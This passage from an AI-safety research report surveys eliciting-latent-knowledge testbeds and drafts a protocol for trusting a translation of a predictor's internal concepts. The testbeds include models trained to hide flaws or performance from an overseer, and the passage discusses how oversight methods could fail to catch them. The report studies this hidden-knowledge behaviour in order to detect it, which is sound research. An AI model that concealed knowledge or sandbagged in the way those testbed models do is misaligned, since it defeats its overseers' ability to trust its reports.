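The new testbed has limits too. After eight times as much unrelated training, the model started reporting 40% of the hard flaws. Finke and colleagues built it to resist most of the attacks they tested, but they didn't test methods that read internal states. They mention that Ryd and colleagues had recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked and prompted models, using a weaker model's work followed by reinforcement learning. This might work on the new model as well. The hard flaws are whole categories, such as memory leaks, so the model may have learned a list of things to hide instead of learning to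 judge what its overseer would miss.

### People already have words for the hidden facts

In nearly all of these testbeds, the hidden fact is something people already have a concept for, such as whether a sum is correct, whether the diamond is in the list, or which ordinary English word is the secret. The base models learned from human writing, so they probably represent these facts in a fairly human way. The testbeds can show whether a method finds the fact despite false answers and generalises from easy cases to hard ones, but they hardly test whether it can translate between different ontologies. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also leaves out this translation.

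Some testbeds make the questioner's position slightly more realistic. Roger and colleagues repeated the vault test with obfuscated code and again found that some techniques beat the baselines without reaching the ceiling. For the secret instruction, Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that can't decode Base64. Finke and colleagues used an overseer that can't find most memory leaks. These changes deprive the questioner of clear names, a way to read the text, or the skill to find bugs, but it still has every concept it needs to understand the answer.

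A stronger test would withhold a concept from the questioner. Suppose a builder simulates a room with a steel ball in a box the camera can't see into. The labels come from a program that models weight and collisions but not magnetism. Its labels correctly state whether the ball is still in the box unless a magnet drags the ball out through a hole in the back. The predictor trains on recordings that continue until somebody opens the box, so it learns what magnets do. A reporter that imitates the labelling program will say the ball is still there after a magnet has pulled it out.

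The predictor might still represent the ball in much the way we do, in which case finding it would be easy. So the builder should also vary what the predictor receives. One version could get a list of objects and their positions. Another could get the strengths of thousands of overlapping waves that together describe the room, none of which corresponds to a ball. This gives four tests:

| | Predictor receives objects | Predictor receives waves |
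|---|---|---|
| No magnets | Reading a familiar concept | Different ontology |
| Magnets | Wrong labels | Different ontology and wrong labels |

If a method does well without magnets but badly with them, it is probably copying the labelling program. If it does well with objects but badly with waves, it can't find the ball in an unfamiliar representation.

The builder can't be sure that waves will produce an unfamiliar representation, because the network may convert them back into objects. To check, the builder can train probes to predict the ball's true position. If a very simple probe finds the ball throughout the network, the ontologies are not very different. If even a powerful probe can't find it, the network may not represent the ball, so a method's failure wouldn't necessarily show a flaw in the method.

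None of the testbeds in this section withholds a concept in this way or deliberately gives the predictor a different ontology. The planted networks in the previous section can have a different ontology, but their labels are correct. Combining the two ideas in a small simulation looks practical, since agents could do most of the building. People would mainly need to decide which concept to withhold and check that the labels are wrong for the intended reason.

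### What to check before release

Several of these testbeds had faults that their builders or later users noticed only afterwards. In two of Johnston and colleagues' question sets, for example, almost every easy statement was true and almost every hard one was false. A method could seem to have failed to find the truth when it had only failed to handle the change in the proportion of true statements.

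| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Train a probe on the true answers, or look for them in the model's private reasoning | The ceiling is close to the floor |
| The model gives false answers | Compare its answers with and without the trigger | The trigger makes little difference |
| Held-out splits | Keep back names, wordings, question types and whole models, and balance true and false answers in each split | Scores drop sharply on new names or wordings |
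| Sealed answers | Reserve a random share of the questions and keep their answers private | A method does better on the public questions |
| Trivial baselines | Try random probes, direct questions, beginning the model's reply for it, and a classifier that reads only the prompt | A baseline matches the method |
| The training trick | Run the method on the original model, and on one trained in the same style with no secret | The method "finds" the secret there too |
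| Repeatability | Use several training recipes and random seeds, and report each result | One recipe or seed accounts for most of the success |

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether models have trained on benchmark questions, recommends setting aside a random sample of the questions as a private set when the benchmark is made. The public and private questions then differ only by chance, so a clear difference in scores suggests a leak. Writing a matching private set later takes more work, and somebody has to show that it matches. The paper also recommends publishing a canary, a unique string of text that helps reveal whether a later model has trained on the benchmark.

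Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models to develop tools, so that they could test the tools on the rest. A builder who expects AI research assistants to use a testbed should go further and, as in ARC's estimation contest, ask for each method as a program and run it on models that no outsider has seen. Otherwise an agent can query a public model without limit and write what it finds into its method.

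## Setting the criteria for accepting a translation

When a method that does well on testbeds is applied to a real predictor, nobody has the true correspondence to compare its translation with. Anyone who wants to rely on that translation needs a criterion for accepting it. A single test won't be enough, because each of the obvious tests has some wrong translation that passes it. One approach is to start with the test that is easiest to run, look for a wrong translation that passes, and add a test that this translation fails.

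### No errors in 300 questions

The cheapest test is to ask the reporter questions it didn't see in training. If its error rate is p, its chance of getting n independent questions right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A reporter with a 1% error rate has just under a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without an error. So if a reporter does this, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. For n questions, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions answered without an error.

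The questions have to be independent, which 300 questions about the same ten episodes would not be. The reporter also must not have been chosen for its score on them. Suppose research assistants submit 1,000 reporters that are each wrong 2% of the time. Each has only about a 0.2% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly, but the chance that at least one does is about 90%. With 1,000 candidates, showing that the selected reporter's error rate is below 1% takes about 985 questions. With a million candidates, it takes about 1,670, so relatively few extra questions are needed to correct for the selection if people know how many candidates there were.

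We can't tell from a low error rate which kind of reporter we have. If two reporters differ on 1% of questions, a random sample of 500 will contain about five that distinguish them. If they differ on one question in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the sample will contain none. In the vault example, people also mislabel exactly these questions, so any that do appear in the sample count against the direct translator.

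Rare errors can matter a lot when a planner searches for good-looking footage. If 0.1% of plans fool the camera, a planner that considers 10,000 plans will come across about ten that do. Their footage looks perfect, so the planner may well choose one.

### Questions that separate two reporters

Looking for disagreements is more efficient than waiting for them. People can deliberately build a human simulator by training a model to predict their own answers from the footage and the actions alone, then run it and the reporter on 50,000 unlabelled episodes. If the two differ on 1% of these, people have about 500 disagreements to study, and they can find out the truth in a sample of them by a labour-intensive method, such as opening the vault.

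Ten of these questions are enough to rule out a plain human simulator, which would get them wrong. Showing that the reporter is accurate on such questions takes many more, since 30 correct answers in a row only show that its error rate is below about 10%.

Some wrong reporters will still pass. One of ARC's counterexamples imitates a more thorough observer, so it could be right in every case that people have the resources to investigate. Another reporter might track something that usually goes along with the diamond, such as the predictor's estimate of the weight on a scale beneath it. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture, the weight drops and the reporter correctly answers "no". It will be wrong if a thief leaves a stone of the same weight, but the test will reveal this only if it includes such a stone.

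### Swapping part of the internal state

Changing the predictor's internal state can expose the scale-reading reporter even if nobody thinks of the stone. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability, to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to a model's inner workings.

The theory starts with an algorithm, meaning a few variables and rules for computing each from the others, and a map from the network's states to the values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network, and if directly setting the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

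Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

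*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One hypothesis is that a network works out whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second pair matches (R), then compares L with R.

| Run | Items | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | Yes | No | No |
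| Source | D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with L from the source | A A B C | No | No | Yes |

The network answers "no" to both original inputs. If the proposed part really holds L, copying it across should change the answer to "yes".

In the vault example, people would take the part of the predictor's state that supposedly represents the diamond in an episode with a theft and copy it into an episode without one. They would then let the predictor continue until it predicts what someone sees on opening the vault. If the part holds the diamond's location, the predicted view should change to an empty pedestal. The part that holds the weight on the scale would fail this test, because the weight is a consequence of where the diamond is and changing it alone shouldn't affect the view.

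A correct translation can also fail a swap test. The predictor may store the diamond's location in two places, so that changing one has no effect. Or the swap may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself and activate normally dormant pathways. A failed swap is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof that the translation is wrong.

### Flexible maps can align almost anything

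Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so copying individual neurons isn't enough. Instead, researchers use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activations h in new coordinates φ(h). They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search, the most successful method on the language models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, φ is essentially a rotation. But causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be that simple.

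Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on φ, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
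- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, this works because φ can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network never computed L. Since each state identifies the input, φ can recover the four items, compute L and R, and use them as coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return a state that makes the rest of the network give the required answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. On the four-item task, rotations did noticeably worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest that L and R are easiest to find in the early layers. With a more flexible map, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

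They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm uses the order of the names to determine who receives the gift. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

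These maps were less accurate on new names, and their accuracy was low when the final test used different names from those used to fit them. A test of a translation should therefore include objects, places and people that played no part in fitting it. This catches a map that has memorised particular cases, but a map that has learned to compute the concept for itself could also pass, in any network that retains its input.

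To catch that, people can fit the same kind of map to a copy of the predictor with random weights. Here are some invented results:

| Kind of map | Accuracy on the predictor | Accuracy on random weights | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies single neurons | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| Rotation | 90% | 55% | 35 |
| Small flexible map | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| Large flexible map | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The large map has the best score but provides almost no evidence about the predictor. The rotation provides the most evidence, although it makes more mistakes. It would be sensible to fix the allowed complexity before looking at the results and to report the whole table. Surprise accounting similarly penalizes an explanation for every coincidence it relies on.

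There is no principled way to choose a limit on the translation's complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same argument about probes. They suggest using rotations if there is reason to believe the network stores the concept along straight directions, and otherwise studying the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A strict limit may also exclude the correct translation. ARC's counterexample to penalising complexity was a predictor so unlike a human that the direct translator is longer than a model of human reasoning. If only a very complex translation works, the verdict should be "undecided".

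### Many explanations can pass at once

Limiting complexity doesn't narrow the candidates to one, even in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits each reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and on average there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them gave 159 perfect matches under interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

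As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't solve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. These are toy networks, but a larger one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

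Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control what the network does. Similarly, if two translations locate the diamond in different neurons but always give the same answer, either will do for asking questions. The choice between them matters when people attach a goal to the diamond, because the result depends on which neurons they connect the goal to.

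The dangerous case is two translations that pass every test and then give different answers about a new plan. People should therefore obtain several translations independently and search for episodes where they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be wrong whenever they differ. If they differ on a share d of questions and have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

so at least one of them has an error rate of d/2 or more. If they differ on 4% of questions, one is wrong at least 2% of the time, and people can know this without labelling any answers.

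Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, since two human simulators agree almost perfectly. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents with shared weights are likely to share mistakes. The translations should come from different labelled episodes and different kinds of map, and preferably from different developers' models.

Testing many concepts together may also help. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as gates were added, up to four. A translation has less freedom when it must locate the diamond, the thief, the camera and the door in a single predictor than when it must locate only the diamond. However, the experiment varied what the network learned, not how many concepts people tested, so this evidence is only suggestive.

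### Quine's rabbit and the scrambled dictionary

Quine argued that even translating a whole language at once wouldn't settle what its words mean. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate "the same", and could keep any of the three meanings by translating that phrase to fit.

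Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right. This indeterminacy of translation goes beyond his point that different theories can make the same predictions, because one of those theories might still be true.

People who study a predictor have more evidence than the linguist, because they can look inside it and change its state. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that even this evidence won't always narrow the options to one translation. But some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If a reporter's "yes" means that the undetached parts of a diamond are in the vault, the owner has nothing to worry about. An acceptance criterion only has to exclude translations that would change the answer to a question somebody might act on.

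A related argument from logic is more worrying. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words stand for. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. Logicians can build such interpretations out of numbers, and training could do something similar with the parts of a predictor. If "diamond" can stand for anything, then training will favour whichever interpretation makes people's labels true, including the wrong labels.

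When people learn to translate between two languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation, but a predictor gives no such feedback. So even a reporter that always gives the true answer under its own interpretation may be useless, because "diamond" may stand for the predictor's concept of an egg.

A reporter that uses only a few features can fit its training labels by accident. The dictionary in SAEScientist-Bench had 131,072 (2¹⁷) features. If those features were independent coin flips, we would expect about one of them to match any given set of 17 yes-or-no labels by chance. A reporter that could combine ten features in any way could match 300 labels. Real features aren't coin flips, but the example shows why a good fit to the training labels is weak evidence that a translation is correct.

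New questions will expose most accidental fits, but not a reporter that works out what people would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Such a reporter is effectively a human simulator, though it could look as if it were reading the predictor. It has to keep changing what the words stand for, so a translation should be a fixed list of where each concept is in the predictor, written down before anyone chooses the final questions. A procedure that finds a new place for "diamond" in each episode shouldn't qualify. Nobody seems to have tested this rule in practice.

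Philosophers who study how names refer suggest another kind of evidence, a concept's history. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on ever since. People could similarly save copies of the predictor throughout training, find the concept in an early, simpler copy, and trace it through later ones. A proposed translation with no connection to that history deserves more suspicion.

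### When a matching concept must exist

The tests so far can expose a bad translation, but they give no reason to expect a good one. Natural latents do, in some cases. Wentworth and Lorell use this name for a hidden variable Λ that satisfies two conditions on a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once we know Λ, neither observation gives us any more information about the other. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, so redundancy means that we can determine Λ from either observation alone. For example, we can tell the colour of a bicycle frame from almost any small patch of a photograph of it.

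Their central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. It follows, as stated at the start of this report, that a human concept that is a natural latent must be a function of whatever variables another agent uses to explain the same two observations. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, the first variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the second.

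Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, because there is real doubt only if the coin is nearly fair. So any variable that explains everything the two batches have in common must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side. Someone who knew the variable could guess the side and be wrong at most about 6% of the time. This is a strong result for such a general theorem, but much too loose to show that an error rate is below 1%.

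The translation result requires the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and to agree on how to divide the world into those two parts. They can disagree about everything else. In the vault, people and the predictor may agree about ordinary episodes, but people want the predictor because it knows more than they do about unusual ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the unusual episodes, where a translation would be most useful.

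The choice of observations matters too. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the views from two cameras, and thieves sometimes fool both. Each view then shows whether there appears to be a diamond, but not whether the diamond is there. The appearance is therefore the better candidate for a natural latent, and the theorem would support a translation of the wrong concept. Today's footage of the diamond's surroundings and the result of a later inspection would be better choices, though they may not determine whether the diamond is there either.

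For accepting a translation, natural latents are most useful as an early check. People can measure how well each of two separate sources reveals the human concept. If both reveal it almost perfectly, people have good reason to expect a counterpart in the predictor and to keep looking if the first search fails. Otherwise, a counterpart may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

### What happened to the bounties

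Many useful concepts satisfy only a weaker form of redundancy. One reader gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but we still don't know it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature in this case a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent is one that each observation reveals almost exactly. If both effects start at about the same temperature, an example might be whether it is cold enough for them to occur.

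In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever there is an approximate stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", but the proof was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report that they found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours. They failed to repair the proof, but their searches suggested the conjecture was true, with the deterministic error never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They thought an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two.

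It took about seven months. In August 2026 Lorell published a proof in Lean, after about a month of working with language models. The proof shows that the total deterministic error is at most C times the total stochastic error, with C = 1,771. Other people, also using AI, soon reduced C to 96.

The size of C matters for using this result in an acceptance test. When C is 96, a stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept, since it contains at most one bit. If C were 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits, which would be useful. C can't be much smaller than 2, because someone has since found a case where the ratio of deterministic to stochastic error is about 1.95.

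In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty for a stronger conjecture, that there is always a largest variable that each observation approximately reveals. Someone has since posted a preprint with a counterexample and asked them to assess it. The translation theorem has its own proof and does not depend on either conjecture.

The first bounty also suggests a way to check that a formal statement matches what people meant. One reader had written a separate formalisation of the conjecture before the proof appeared, and the proof also worked for that version. Similarly, two groups could independently write down what "the diamond is in the vault" should mean before either sees a candidate translation.

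### When no human concept fits

A protocol that only allows "yes" and "no" will force a match where none exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is really a collection of different problems. In the easier cases, one model is just a more detailed version of the other. In harder ones the concepts are incommensurable, or the goal is about something that doesn't exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. An acceptance protocol should therefore allow several verdicts:

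| What people find | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One translation passes every test | Accept it for a stated use |
| The human concept matches several internal ones that sometimes give different answers | "It depends what you mean", with the alternatives |
| A search that reliably finds similar concepts finds nothing | "The predictor doesn't seem to represent this" |
| Part of the predictor affects important predictions, but no human concept or short combination of concepts describes it | "No human concept fits" |
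| Anything else | "Undecided" |

The third and fourth verdicts are easy to give too early, after only a few failed probes. The search should first have to find control concepts, which the predictor needs for predictions it is known to get right. If it finds all 30 of 30 comparable concepts, its miss rate is probably below 10%. If we initially think the predictor is as likely to represent the concept as not, and the search never reports a false match, then a failed search with a 10% miss rate leaves about a 9% chance that the predictor represents the concept. With a 40% miss rate, the chance is about 29%, which is too high to conclude that the concept is absent.

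A finding that no human concept fits should also come with evidence that the unexplained part matters. People can swap its value between episodes and check that the predictions change, then try to predict its value from human concepts on new episodes, under the same complexity limit as any other translation. If their predictions are little better than guessing, they should give the part a temporary name and study when it is active. Until they understand it, a cautious planner should avoid plans that depend heavily on it.

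The verdict can also differ between episodes, so a reporter should be able to call an episode unclear, such as one in which a thief has replaced half the diamond's atoms. To stop a reporter from calling everything unclear, the protocol should set a minimum share of episodes that the reporter has to answer, and should count "unclear" as an error wherever people have established a clear answer.

### A draft protocol

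The thresholds below are starting points for a translation of a single yes-or-no concept, and people should adjust them to the harm a wrong answer could cause. Before testing starts, they should write down the intended use, the complexity limit and the number of candidates, and freeze the translation.

| Test | Draft threshold | Wrong translation it should catch | What supports the test |
|---|---|---|---|
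| Held-out questions | No errors in 1,000 | One that fits the training labels by accident | Statistics, for questions of the same kind |
| Questions where a human simulator is wrong | No errors in 300 | A plain human simulator | Testbeds where models give false answers, plus the argument from ELK |
| Swaps of the internal state, with new objects and places | 95% of predictions change as expected | One that reads a side effect, such as the weight on the scale | Experiments on small networks and language models |
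| The same search on random weights | At least 30 points worse | A map that does the work itself | Sutter and colleagues' theorem and experiments; the threshold is a guess |
| Comparison of three independent translations | People investigate every disagreement they can find | One of several that fit the same evidence | Méloux and colleagues show the need in tiny networks; the remedy rests on argument |
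| One fixed list of where each concept is | No exceptions | One that reinterprets the words for each question | Argument only |
| Whether two separate sources each reveal the concept | No threshold; guides how long to search | None directly | A theorem, with assumptions that may not hold for the predictor |

The second test will usually take the most work, because people have to establish the truth in 300 cases where their first judgement was wrong. If they can manage only 30, they can still use the translation where an error rate of up to 10% in such cases would be tolerable, for instance to decide which episodes to examine more closely. They shouldn't rely on it alone to approve plans.

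The swap test could also reject a good translation, for the reasons given earlier. If a translation passes everything else but only 80% of swaps work, people should look for a second copy of the concept in the predictor before rejecting the translation. If they find one and revise the translation, they would need new questions for the final test, because they would have made the revision after seeing the results on the old ones.

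Before using the protocol on a real predictor, people should run it on testbeds with planted concepts and see how often it accepts a wrong translation or rejects the right one. Agents could do much of this work, and other agents could try to construct wrong translations that pass. Each wrong translation that passes would be a reason to add a test or tighten a threshold.

Some wrong translations might still pass. For example, the predictor might have a concept that matches "diamond" in every case people can investigate and differs only in situations that no current planner can bring about. An acceptance should therefore name the version of the predictor, the kinds of episode and the planner it covers. It should lapse when someone retrains the predictor or connects it to a planner that searches much harder, because a stronger search is more likely to find the cases the tests missed.
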